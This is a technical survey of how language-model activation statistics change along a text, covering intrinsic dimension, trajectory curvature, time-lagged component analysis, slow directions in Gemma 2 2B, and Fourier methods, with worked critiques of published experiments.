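For the third measurement, Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the span of the $w$ activations before it. The projection is the weighted sum of those earlier activations that is closest to the current one. With $w = 500$, the projections captured up to 80% of the variance.

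Five hundred vectors can capture a substantial share of an activation's squared length simply because there are so many of them. If an activation is equally likely to point in any direction in $d$-dimensional space, a random $w$-dimensional subspace captures $w/d$ of its squared length on average. For $w = 500$, that is 22% with Gemma's 2,304 channels and 12% with Llama's 4,096.

A shared mean can raise the baseline further. If the mean made up half the squared length and were not subtracted, almost any context would reproduce that half, and Gemma's baseline would be about 61%. Lubana and colleagues avoid most of this problem by subtracting a mean computed over the target positions and measuring variance across texts, which excludes whatever the texts have in common.

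Their centring does not help with unequal variances, though. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and unrelated activations span those directions first. If direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ and the activations are Gaussian, the span of $w$ unrelated activations captures a share of about $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of it, where $\kappa$ is the number that makes these shares sum to $w$. For 2,304 channels and 500 unrelated activations, this gives:

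| How the variance is distributed | Share captured |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all directions | 22% |
| Half of it in 100 directions | 51% |
| 80% of it in 100 directions | 80% |

So an unrelated context could also reach 80% if the variance were concentrated enough. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline, but their methods appendix does not define it. A direct control would project each activation onto 500 activations from the same positions in another text. Only the excess over that control would measure dependence within a text.

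Capturing variance is also a weaker result than predicting it. The projection's weights, up to 500 of them, are fitted to the activation being reproduced, whereas a forecast would have to fix them beforehand. When Lubana and colleagues trained a more constrained module to rebuild Gemma's activations from their context, it explained 29 to 40% of the variance, even though its weights could also depend on the current activation.

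A high share of explained variance would not be evidence against stationarity. In a stationary scalar series with a lag-one correlation of 0.9, each value explains 81% of the variance of the next.

### Three sources of change

Three different processes can make activation statistics change along a text, and each calls for its own test.

The mean activation may differ between positions, as it did in the work of Song and Zhong and of Dong and colleagues. If subtracting each position's mean makes the similarity map and the effective rank flat, the differences in means are enough to explain the variation in both.

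An activation at position 500 can also draw on far more text than one at position 5, so the covariance of activations may change with position even after the mean at each position is subtracted. To test for this, one can run the same passage after different amounts of related text. Adding text also moves the passage to a later position, so each run needs a control in which unrelated text of the same length precedes the passage.

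Changes of topic are different, because they can make each text look non-stationary while the population of texts is stationary. Suppose a text is always in one of two states, 1 or −1, starts in either with equal probability, and switches with probability 0.01 at each token. A 200-token text will contain about two abrupt changes. Yet across texts, the mean is 0 at every position, and the autocorrelation at lag $\tau$ is $0.98^\tau$ everywhere. Averages over many texts at fixed positions therefore cannot detect such changes, and the rising effective rank in Gemma and Llama is not evidence of them. The exception is text with a conventional order, such as articles that all open with a summary, but starting each text at a random point in its document mostly removes this problem.

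Detecting changes within texts requires aligning the texts at the points where the changes occur. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) aligns stories at sentence boundaries. Local intrinsic dimension was highest at the last word of a sentence. The step from one token's activation to the next was largest immediately afterwards, as was surprisal, the negative log probability that the model gave to the actual word. This pattern may reflect a real reorganization between sentences, but that interpretation depends on screening out tokens with massive activation values. In models that have such values at full stops, they alone would make the steps into and out of a full stop enormous.

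### Dimension within one text

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* estimated how many dimensions the tokens of a single text occupy in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, using 2,244 prompts from the Pile, each cut to 1,024 tokens.

Its main estimator, GRIDE, estimates dimension from distances to nearest neighbours. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the number of points within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so reaching twice as many neighbours multiplies the distance by about $2^{1/d}$. The factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. GRIDE takes the ratio of two such distances at every token, here to the fourth and second neighbours, and finds the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. For the second and first neighbours, this estimate is the reciprocal of the average log ratio, so an average of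 0.1 gives a dimension of 10.

The dimension estimates were on the order of 10 and peaked in early to middle layers. Shuffling the input tokens raised the peak. For one prompt, the study shuffled blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1 token, and the peak rose as the blocks got smaller. (Shuffling the stored activations would not change the estimates, because the distances between points don't depend on their order.) In all four models, prompts with a higher dimension also had a higher average surprisal. The activations of coherent text seem to lie on a lower-dimensional surface than those of disordered text.

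According to the same study, Cheng and colleagues found the reverse when they compared only the last token of each prompt across a whole dataset. Shuffled text had a lower dimension, and their estimates were typically around 40. The study attributes the discrepancy to the weak connection in meaning between different prompts, which inflates the dataset's dimension. This explains the estimates of around 40 better than it explains why shuffling had the opposite effect. A plausible reason for the opposite effect is that shuffling removes both the content that a prompt's tokens share and the content that distinguishes one prompt from another.

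Two other estimators gave results qualitatively similar to GRIDE's. One uses all the distances within a neighbourhood, and the other uses the volume of the shape that a point's neighbours form. The absolute values depend on the estimator and the neighbourhood size, so a dimension of 10 from one study is not comparable with a dimension of 12 from another.

A further measure appears in work by Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Their participation ratio is an effective rank of the tokens in one sequence, computed after subtracting the sequence mean. The three measures answer different questions:

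| Measure | Activations compared | Effect of a shared mean | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, Lubana and colleagues | One position, many texts | Lowers the result | Directions that share the squared length |
| GRIDE on one prompt | All tokens of one text | None | Coordinates needed locally |
| Participation ratio, Hosseini and colleagues | Tokens of one sequence | None | Directions that share the variance |

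A rise in the first with position is therefore compatible with a fall in either of the others.

Dependence between tokens is a problem for GRIDE, which assumes that the ratios at different points are independent. A token's nearest neighbour may be the token beside it, and the estimate then partly describes the path of the series instead of the surface the path lies on. Analysts of physical time series commonly exclude neighbours that are close in time, and doing the same would make sense here.

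The study also recommends using at least about 500 tokens per prompt. A linear classifier trained on the dimension at each layer of Llama 3 separated malicious from harmless prompts with accuracies of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90 on three datasets. On prompts of only 100 to 200 tokens, these fell to 0.79, 0.60 and 0.89. The third dataset is a weak test because its attacks come from a jailbreak collection and its harmless texts from the Pile, so the classifier could separate them by source.

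### Curvature as a function of autocorrelation

Dimension ignores the order of the tokens. Curvature uses it, by measuring how sharply the series of activations bends. Let $v_k=x_{k+1}-x_k$ be the step from one activation to the next. The curvature at $k$ is the angle between successive steps:

$$\theta_k=\arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert}.$$

An angle of 0 degrees means the series continues straight ahead, and 180 degrees means it turns back. Researchers usually average the angle over a text and say that a layer "straightens" the text if its average is lower than the first layer's.

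For a stationary series, the autocorrelation nearly determines the average angle. Centre the activations, which leaves the steps unchanged, and scale them to an average squared length of 1. Multiplying out $(x_{k+1}-x_k)\cdot(x_{k+2}-x_{k+1})$ gives four dot products, whose average is $2c(1)-c(2)-1$. The average squared length of a step is $2(1-c(1))$. The typical cosine is therefore about

$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{2c(1)-c(2)-1}{2(1-c(1))}=-\frac12+\frac{c(1)-c(2)}{2(1-c(1))}.$$

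This is an approximation because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. It should be close when the activations have similar lengths and vary in many directions.

| Series | $c(1)$ | $c(2)$ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | 0 | 0 | 120° |
| Independent tokens plus a constant offset for each text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 120° |
| Slight decline between lags 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 115° |
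| Geometric decay | 0.8 | 0.64 | 96° |

For independent tokens, the angle between successive steps is 120 degrees rather than 90 because the steps share a point. If $x_{k+1}$ lies far out in some direction, the first step goes towards it and the second comes back.

In the second form of the equation, the departure from 120 degrees depends only on how much similarity is lost between lags 1 and 2 relative to the loss between lags 0 and 1. The topic of a text, or anything else that adds the same vector to all its activations, has no effect. Curvature therefore has one advantage over the raw autocorrelation, whose flat tail in deep layers comes from such offsets. The angle reaches 90 degrees when the two losses are equal, as in a random walk, where each step is independent of the last.

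### What straightening has to do with prediction

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, brought the measure from vision research to language models. They hypothesized that models straighten the path of a sentence's activations so that the next activation can be predicted by linear extrapolation, that is, by repeating the last step.

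They measured 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The average angle fell from the first layer to the middle ones, and rose again for some sentences in later layers. An untrained copy showed no systematic change. This fits the equation, because attention in an untrained model is nearly uniform and mostly adds a common offset. Among five models of 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, larger ones straightened more. In 12-layer models, straightening increased as the training data grew from 1 to 10 to 100 million words, but did not increase further at a billion. Sentences with lower surprisal under a simple model of three-word sequences were also straighter in the middle layers.

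In another experiment, GPT-2 XL continued 5,815 sentences from their first three tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Its seven-token continuations were straighter than the real ones. Hosseini and Fedorenko consider this perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis. But text generated this way tends to be more repetitive than human text and to use more common words, and either difference could change the short-lag autocorrelation.

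The angles between successive steps are too large for linear extrapolation, which predicts the next activation by repeating the last step. When successive steps have equal length, this beats repeating the last activation only if the angle is below 60 degrees. The average drops in angle that Hosseini and Fedorenko plot are all smaller than 20 degrees, so if the first layer is near the 120 degrees of independent tokens, the middle layers are still above 100. For the series with $c(1)=0.4$ and $c(2)=0.3$, the average squared error is 3.4 for repeating the last step, 1.2 for repeating the last activation and 1.0 for guessing the mean. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) also reports that direction barely persists from one step to the next at the layer it calls predictive, and describes each word there as effectively a fresh computation.

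Massive values may contribute to the drop in curvature in short sentences. If the first token has a massive value, the first step is very large and lies almost entirely along one channel, so its angle with the next step is close to 90 degrees. A sentence of 10 tokens has eight angles, and changing one of them from 120 to 90 degrees lowers the average by almost 4 degrees. This effect would appear only in trained models and only at the depths where massive values exist, which are roughly the depths where straightening appears. Massive values cannot be the whole explanation, because later work that avoided the first tokens also found the lowest curvature in middle layers.

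In later work with longer contexts, Hosseini and colleagues measured straightening in Gemma 2 27B on 600 narrative passages. They found the most in layers 15 to 25, and much less after shuffling the tokens. They then gave the model lists of words produced by random walks on a 6-by-6 grid with a word at each point, so consecutive words were neighbours on the grid. Five-token test walks were straighter in the last 64 tokens of a long context than near the beginning ($t=-7.46$, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations). Having seen the same test walk earlier in the context made no difference ($p=0.95$), so the effect does not come from copying.

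The model learned the grid, since it came to predict valid next words over invalid ones. But its straightening cannot reflect extrapolation, because the next step of a random walk does not depend on the direction of the last. If the activations encoded the current location as a point on a flat map, the average angle away from the edges would be 90 degrees, because the walk continues straight, turns left, turns right and turns back equally often. The average for unrelated words is 120 degrees, so learning the map alone can straighten the series by up to 30 degrees.

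The grid experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of accumulated context, but its test walks in long contexts also came at later positions. Hosseini and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 across context lengths between average straightening and the model's scores for valid next words. They tested only five lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and both quantities rose with length, so a high correlation is unsurprising. In tasks with a few worked examples followed by a question, straightening appeared only where the format repeated, and was unrelated to whether the model could solve the task. This is consistent with straightening being a measure of local similarity, but harder to reconcile with it being a general mechanism of prediction.

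Hosseini and colleagues also report Menger curvature as a complementary measure. They scale every step to length 1 before computing it, which makes it equal to $2\sin(\theta/2)$ at each bend, so it adds no information beyond the angle.

### Does curvature add anything?

The equation concerns averages, but curvature might still be informative about individual tokens. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) tested this in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. At each token after the sixth, they averaged the last three angles and used the result to predict the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, higher curvature was associated with higher entropy. The correlation was greatest around the straightest layers, at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for roughly 2% of the variance in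 entropy. In Pythia, the correlation increased sharply after about 0.7% of training, when the middle layers also began to straighten.

King and colleagues compared curvature with activation length and step length, which were more weakly related to entropy or became related to it later. They also tested whether curvature improved predictions based on word frequency. They did not control for the similarities at lags 1 and 2, which determine the average angle. One could add the two recent similarities to the regression, or generate Gaussian series with the same lagged covariances as the real activations and compare their angles. Until someone runs such a test, straightening is best understood as a summary of short-lag autocorrelation that ignores constant offsets.

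King and colleagues also displaced one activation in a middle layer by a fifth of the length of the step to the next token, let the model finish its computation, and recorded the changes in curvature and entropy. They repeated this 300 times per token, with directions from five sources. The two changes correlated most strongly when the displacements were in the plane of the last two steps, and they also correlated reliably when the displacements were along the main directions of the text's own steps. Displacements in arbitrary directions, in random planes or along the main directions of activations in general produced no reliable correlation. They conclude that entropy depends selectively on curvature along the path of the text.

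The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because geometry alone would produce much of it. A small displacement changes the angle only through its component in the plane of the last two steps, whereas entropy can respond to all 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL. If entropy responds equally to each, even a perfect relationship within the plane would give a correlation of only $\sqrt{2/1600}\approx0.035$ for arbitrary displacements, since the other 1,598 dimensions change entropy without changing the angle. A near-zero correlation for arbitrary displacements was therefore expected whether or not curvature matters.

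The positive correlation within the plane is more informative, since the correlations would average zero over tokens if the angle were irrelevant. But reducing the angle means moving the activation at $k$ along the previous step, $x_{k-1}-x_{k-2}$, which adds some of what distinguishes the previous token's activation from the one before it. The model may become more certain because it receives more information about a recent token, not because the path is straighter. In late layers of Pythia the correlation was negative, although the displacements there also disrupted the model's ranking of next tokens. King and colleagues do not interpret this negative correlation.

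Finally, they trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens, some with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8 and others with a reward for it. The penalty slightly lowered entropy on all three test datasets, and the reward raised it on two. For this comparison they kept only the sentences whose curvature had moved in the intended direction under both kinds of training. The loss on held-out text was about the same in all conditions, so the straighter models were slightly more confident but no better at predicting the next token.

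## Slow and fast directions

Autocorrelation and curvature each summarize all directions of activation space at once, so a few slowly changing directions can go unnoticed among many fast ones. Suppose that a model has two uncorrelated channels. Channel 1 has variance 10 and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.1, and channel 2 has variance 1 and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9. Then

$$\Gamma(0)=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma(1)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

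The autocorrelation of the whole activation is 1.9/11, or about 0.17, which does not show that channel 2 barely changes between neighbouring tokens. Principal component analysis selects channel 1, which has 91% of the variance. Channel 1 also has the larger lagged covariance, 1 compared with 0.9, because its values are much larger. Finding the persistent channel requires dividing each channel's lagged covariance by its variance.

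Researchers who simulate molecules have the same problem. In *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction* (2013), Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues point out that a molecule's largest movements aren't always its slowest, so principal components can miss the slow changes that matter most. *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation* (2017) illustrates this with a two-dimensional system in which the first principal component doesn't separate the slow coordinate from fast noise, but a method that uses the time order of the data does.

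### Time-lagged component analysis

That method is time-lagged component analysis. For a direction $w$, the projection $w\cdot x_t$ has the autocorrelation

$$\rho=\frac{w^\top\Gamma(\tau)\,w}{w^\top\Gamma(0)\,w}.$$

To find the direction with the highest value, hold the denominator at 1 and set the gradient of the numerator equal to $\rho$ times the gradient of the denominator. The result is a generalised eigenproblem:

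$$\tfrac12\big(\Gamma(\tau)+\Gamma(\tau)^\top\big)\,w=\rho\,\Gamma(0)\,w.$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that each eigenvalue is the lag-$\tau$ autocorrelation of the activations projected onto its eigenvector. The first eigenvector is the most persistent direction at lag $\tau$, and each later one is the most persistent among directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier projections. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.9 for channel 2 and 0.1 for channel 1.

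Perez-Hernandez and colleagues advise against inverting $\Gamma(0)$ directly, because this is often numerically unstable. One can instead compute the principal components, divide each by its standard deviation, and find the ordinary eigenvectors of the symmetrised lagged covariance of the rescaled data. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues convert an eigenvalue $\rho$ to a timescale with $-\tau/\ln|\rho|$, which gives 9.5 tokens for channel 2 and 0.4 for channel 1. The formula assumes exponential decay, so if different lags give very different timescales, the assumption is wrong.

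Small errors in the direction matter when the fast channels have high variance. Tilting $w$ by 10 degrees from channel 2 towards channel 1 lowers the autocorrelation from 0.9 to 0.71. The method also maximizes autocorrelation, so it will find some persistence even in pure noise. With $n$ independent tokens and $d$ channels, the largest eigenvalue is about $\sqrt{2d/n}$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. For 2,304 channels and 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, that is 0.21. It is therefore important to measure the timescales on texts not used in the fit.

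Slow feature analysis, which researchers developed as a model of learning in the visual system, approaches the problem through differences. *How slow is slow?* (2009) describes four steps:

1. Expand the data with a set of fixed functions, such as products of channels.
2. Rescale the result to have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
3. Find the direction in which the differences between successive points vary least.
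4. Project the data onto that direction.

For a projection $y_t$ with variance 1, the average squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{t+1}-y_t)^2\big]=2-2\rho(1),$$

so minimising it means maximising the lag-one autocorrelation. The values for the two channels are 1.8 and 0.2. Without the expansion in the first step, slow feature analysis is therefore equivalent to time-lagged component analysis at lag 1, a result that *Collective variable discovery in the age of machine learning* (2021) credits to Wiskott and co-workers. Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, restate the method in terms of correlation and extend it to longer lags. A single longer lag can mislead, since a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 has an autocorrelation of 1 at lag 2. Adding up several lags largely avoids this.

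The method also ignores the direction of time. According to *Deflation reveals dynamical structure in nondominant reaction coordinates* (2019), it gives the best linear description of slow processes if the dynamics are reversible, meaning they have the same statistics forwards and backwards. Text is not reversible. Suppose that the activation cycles through $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Each activation determines the next, but the lagged covariance matrix at lag 1 has off-diagonal entries of 0.5 and −0.5. Symmetrising the matrix cancels these entries, so every eigenvalue is zero. Dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a full transition matrix, would detect the cycle.

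The direction used to read a slow variable can differ from the direction along which the model writes it. For example, suppose the activation is $(n, n+s)$, where $n$ is fast noise with variance 10 and $s$ is a slow variable with variance 1. Projecting onto $(-1,1)$ cancels the noise and leaves $s$, but changing $s$ moves the activation along $(0,1)$. Multiplying the reading direction by $\Gamma(0)$ gives this writing direction, which is the one to use to change $s$.

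### Slow directions in Gemma 2 2B

A preliminary 2026 experiment applied the method to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. The experiment fitted 256 time-lagged directions on 4,000 of the documents and measured timescales on the rest. The comparison groups were 256 principal components and 512 random directions.

The 90th percentile of the timescales was 17 tokens among the time-lagged directions and one token in both comparison groups. The author then defined a direction's excess timescale as the amount by which its timescale exceeded the median for random directions, and found that 31 directions accounted for about 80% of the total excess. That total covers only the candidate directions, so the percentage depends on which candidates the author chose to include.

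To check whether the whole space spanned by the 31 directions was slow, the author drew 512 random directions within it and did the same for several other spaces:

| Space | Median timescale (tokens) | Share slower than 95% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 31 slow directions | 25 | 100% |
| First 31 principal components | 1.5 | 50% |
| First 128 principal components | 1 | 29% |
| First 256 principal components | 1 | 15% |

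The 31 directions vary widely in timescale. The slowest has a timescale of 492 tokens. Random mixtures of the five slowest have a median timescale of 116 tokens, compared with 14 for mixtures of the 17th to 31st. The results were nearly the same on two separate sets of 500 documents, so the directions are not artefacts of fitting.

The longest timescales may be an artifact of token position. The author subtracted a single mean for all positions when fitting, so any direction along which documents drift steadily from beginning to end would look extremely slow, even if it encoded only position. Repeating the fit after subtracting the positional means would test this. A 1,024-token document also contains only about two stretches of 492 tokens, so it provides very little evidence about persistence over that distance.

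Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the 90th percentile timescale from 17 tokens to 1. If the author shuffled stored activations, this was bound to happen, because the timescale measurement subtracts each document's mean. Shuffling the text before running the model would be more informative, but it would also break up tables, lists and clusters of related words. A direction that responds to digits would be slow in any document with a table, even at layer 0. The experiment doesn't include layer 0 or an untrained model for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the slowness comes from the model rather than the text.

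The slow directions also overlapped more with the outputs of attention blocks than random directions did, after a correction for overlap with the principal components. One would expect this if attention carries slow information across positions, but the author treats the result as exploratory.

### Why deleting principal components removes slowness

The author also deleted sets of directions from the stored activations and remeasured the timescales of other time-lagged directions, fitted on separate documents. Deleting the slow directions removed almost all of the persistence. Deleting the same number of leading principal components removed just as much, while deleting 256 random directions had hardly any effect. The result for the principal components seems paradoxical because they are individually fast and the first 31 contain only 9% of the squared length of the 31 slow directions, although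 the first 256 contain 52%.

A slow variable can be spread over components that are each fast. For example, four uncorrelated components with variance 1 could each get a quarter of their variance from a slow variable with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, and the rest from noise that cancels when the four are added. Each component would then have an autocorrelation of only 0.225, but their sum would have 0.9. With a hundred components, each would have an autocorrelation of 0.009. The author gives the same explanation in terms of covariances between different components at different positions.

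The overlap of 52% also understates how much the slow directions depend on the leading components. If a direction has weight $c_i$ on component $i$, and that component has variance $\lambda_i$, the variance of the projection is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2.$$

The overlap counts only the $c_i^2$, not the components' variances. If the first 256 components have 20 times the variance of the others, they supply 0.52 × 20 = 10.4 units of the projection's variance and the rest supply 0.48, so the first 256 account for 96% of the total. After deletion, the remaining 4% would have only about 4% of the original autocorrelation, unless the remaining components contained other slow variables. Time-lagged component analysis tends to produce such directions because it divides by the variance, which gives weak components large weights.

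The deletions do not show that all the slow information was gone, because the author kept the test directions fixed instead of fitting new ones to the edited activations. In the earlier example with the activation $(n, n+s)$, deleting channel 1 lowers the autocorrelation along the fixed direction from 0.9 to 0.17, even though channel 1 contains none of $s$. The autocorrelation drops because the direction used channel 1 to subtract the noise $n$ from channel 2. If a third channel also carried $n$, a new fit could recover $s$ exactly. Refitting after the deletion is therefore necessary to support the claim that the 31 directions, or the leading principal components, hold nearly all of the persistence.

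*Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) tested whether a transformer treats slow variables differently from fast ones. It used sequences from Markov chains, whose slow and fast patterns can be calculated exactly, and measured how perturbations along these patterns faded across layers. When correlations in the sequence were long, the transformer preserved perturbations along slow patterns better than those along fast ones, while a network that processed each token separately suppressed both at nearly the same rate. When correlations were shorter, the transformer preserved perturbations along fast patterns better.

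### Held and updated values

In the Gemma experiment, most of a sample of slow directions tracked register, subject area, formatting, website templates or debris from web scraping, such as leftover menu text. These labels came from the passages with the highest and lowest projections onto the directions. The median direction in the slow space had at least eight consecutive tokens in its top 5% in 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for mixtures of the first 31 principal components, so the slow directions do not depend on a few odd pages. But the labels rely on a small sample and simple text patterns, and almost any direction yields a plausible label if one looks only at its extremes.

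Slowly changing information can also include the text's subject matter. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries whose features carry a state from token to token, each with its own timescale. In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the states of the slowest 1% of features separated exam questions from five subjects more clearly in a two-dimensional plot than the model's own activations did. However, a state that combines many tokens averages out differences between individual words, which alone would make the clusters clearer.

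The author distinguishes between a held value, which stays steady throughout a passage, and an updated value, which changes as the text proceeds. Whether a passage is a privacy notice is a held value. The number of characters so far in the current line is an updated value, and Anthropic researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a model represents this number along a strongly curved line in a low-dimensional part of the residual stream. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Teixeira and colleagues found that transformers linearly represent the probabilities of the hidden states that could have generated a sequence. These probabilities are also updated values, because they change as each token arrives.

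A timescale is a poor way to find updated values. Suppose that each line has 16 tokens and that a direction encodes the fraction $f$ of the line that the model has read. Two positions whose fractions differ by $f$ then have the autocorrelation

$$1-6f(1-f).$$

This gives 0.65 at lag 1, 0.34 at lag 2, 0.09 at lag 3 and −0.13 at lag 4. The direction's timescale would be only two or three tokens, even if the model keeps an exact count throughout a thousand-token document. If the count lies along a curve, it doesn't rise steadily along any single direction, and the timescale may be even shorter.

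The Gemma experiment's estimator subtracts the document mean, so its slow directions must also vary within documents, for example when an article ends and a copyright notice begins. To distinguish held values from updated ones, the author proposes using texts with a known running quantity, such as proofs or code, and regressing each projection on that quantity within documents. Until someone does this, the evidence that the slow space holds intermediate results of reasoning is very weak.

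### Fourier analysis across positions

Fourier analysis separates slow from fast changes without choosing a direction first. It writes a series as a sum of waves and measures the strength of each. For the centred projections $y_t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the power at frequency $f$ is

$$P(f)=\frac1T\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\,e^{-2\pi i f t}\Big|^2,$$

where $f$ is in cycles per token. The highest meaningful frequency is 1/2, a wave that changes sign at every token. For a long stationary series with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected power depends only on the autocorrelation:

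$$S(f)=\sigma^2\Big[1+2\sum_{h\ge1}\rho(h)\cos(2\pi f h)\Big].$$

The spectrum and the autocorrelation therefore contain the same information. Independent tokens have a flat spectrum, and persistent series have more power at low frequencies. Dividing the number of tokens by the bracketed term at $f=0$ gives the effective sample size of a mean, which accounts for dependence between tokens.

If the autocorrelations of the two channels decay geometrically, the power of channel 1 falls from 12.2 at the lowest frequency to 8.2 at the highest, while that of channel 2 falls from 19 to 0.05. Channel 2 has more power than channel 1 only at wavelengths longer than about 80 tokens. In the sum of the two spectra, channel 2 appears as a narrow peak at the lowest frequencies.

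Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split each text's activations into a slow part and a fast part, choosing the cut-off frequency so that the two parts had equal energy. They then compared each part with dictionary codes and found that codes from ordinary SAEs resembled the fast part more than the slow part.

If the slow and fast parts must have equal energy, the cut-off between them depends on the data. For independent tokens, the slow part would contain every wave longer than 4 tokens. For a series like channel 2, the cut-off would be at 60 tokens. For the two channels together, it would be at about 5 tokens, and 83% of the slow part's energy would come from channel 1. The slow part of the activations therefore differs from their projection onto slow directions, because fast noise also has low-frequency components. Any sequence mean left in the data would count as the slowest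 component, and if it made up more than half of the energy, no cut-off could divide the energy equally.

A spectrum also averages over the whole text. If the first half is a table and the second half is prose, the spectrum mixes the two and does not show where the table ends. Gradual changes in the positional mean add power at low frequencies, which looks like slow variation in content. A massive activation is a single spike, so it adds equal power at every frequency. In a 512-token text, one value of 2,557 adds about 12,800 to the power at each frequency. If the other values have size 0.3 in 4,096 channels, all of them together contribute only about 370. The spectrum would look flat even if the ordinary tokens were strongly persistent.

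Slow waves are hard to tell apart in short texts. In a text of 128 tokens, the two lowest frequencies above zero have periods of 128 and 64 tokens, with nothing in between. The transform also treats the end of the text as if it joined the beginning. A steady upward drift therefore has a large jump at the join, and only 61% of its power appears at the lowest frequency above zero, with the rest spread over higher ones. Fading out both ends of the series reduces this leakage but blurs neighbouring frequencies. *Beyond Position* (2024) does this with a Hann window in its study of attention weights. It also pads the series with zeros, which makes the curve smoother but does not add resolution. The power estimated from a single text has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, however long the text is, so researchers need to average over many texts.

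### Spectral studies of language models

*Fourier Transformer* (2023) averaged the power spectra of RoBERTa's activations over channels and texts. The spectrum was almost flat at the word embeddings, apart from several low-frequency spikes. Power became more concentrated at low frequencies in deeper layers. This agrees with Cagnetta and Acevedo's finding that autocorrelation grows with depth in newer models. But RoBERTa reads text in both directions, so its activations can also share context from later tokens.

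Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, tested what different frequencies encode. They applied the discrete cosine transform to each channel of BERT's activations, kept one band of frequencies, reversed the transform, and trained classifiers on the result. The discrete cosine transform reflects a series at its ends instead of joining them, so it puts over 98% of a steady drift's power into its slowest wave.

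| Wave numbers kept | Period in a 512-token text | Task with its best accuracy in this band |
|---|---|---|
| 130–511 | 2–8 tokens | Part of speech |
| 34–129 | 8–30 tokens | None |
| 9–33 | 31–114 tokens | Type of utterance, such as an apology |
| 2–8 | 128–512 tokens | None |
| 0–1 | 1,024 tokens or constant | Topic |

The periods follow from the transform's formula, in which wave $k$ takes $2T/k$ tokens per cycle. Tamkin and colleagues list periods a quarter as long, including 1 to 2 tokens for the top band, which is below the two-token minimum. They assign the middle band to sentences, but with the correct periods its waves are closer to the length of a paragraph.

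The ordering of the tasks still makes sense. Even in its best band, part-of-speech accuracy was lower than with unfiltered activations, whereas topic accuracy was much higher. Averaging probably explains much of the topic result. Wave 0 is the mean over the text, so the filter gives every token almost the same vector, which summarizes the entire document. The result shows that the average contains topic information, but not that a single activation contains it in a form the model can use.

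Tamkin and colleagues then restricted different channels of BERT's last layer to different frequency bands and continued training. Topic accuracy rose from 32% to 51% and utterance accuracy from 47% to 54%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. The modified model was also better at predicting words in the middle of a 100-token gap. *Spectral Probing* (2022) replaced the fixed bands with filters learned for each task and compared the results across languages.

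Applying these filters to a decoder-only model would create the same problem as subtracting the sequence mean, because each filtered activation would depend on later tokens. When studying what information is available to the model at a given position, researchers should average only over earlier activations.

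## Models of how activations evolve

A model that predicts each activation from the previous one can detect a cycle, which time-lagged component analysis cannot. The simplest model applies the same matrix at every step, and more elaborate ones switch between several matrices. Most published versions leave out the next token, although the next activation depends heavily on it.

### One matrix for every step

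A linear autoregression predicts each activation from the one before:

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+b+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

It assumes that the same matrix $A$ and offset $b$ apply at every position, that the relationship is linear, and that earlier activations add nothing once $x_t$ is known. For a stationary series, the matrix with the smallest average squared error is

$$A=\Gamma(1)^\top\,\Gamma(0)^{-1}.$$

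With 4,096 channels, $A$ has 16.8 million entries, so researchers usually reduce the number of dimensions first or penalise large entries.

For the cycle $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$, the formula gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns every activation by a quarter circle and predicts the next one perfectly.

Dynamic mode decomposition, a method from fluid mechanics, splits $A$ into its eigenvectors $\varphi_j$, called modes, and their eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. If the centred activation at $t$ is the sum of the modes with amplitudes $a_j$, the forecast for $h$ tokens later is

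$$\hat x_{t+h}=\sum_j a_j\,\lambda_j^{\,h}\,\varphi_j.$$

Each eigenvalue describes what happens to its mode in the forecast:

| Eigenvalue | Forecast along the mode |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrinks by 10% per token and halves in 6.6 tokens |
| −0.9 | Shrinks at the same rate and changes sign at every token |
| 0.78 ± 0.45i | Repeats every 12 tokens and shrinks to 28% in that time |
| 1.05 | Grows by 5% per token |

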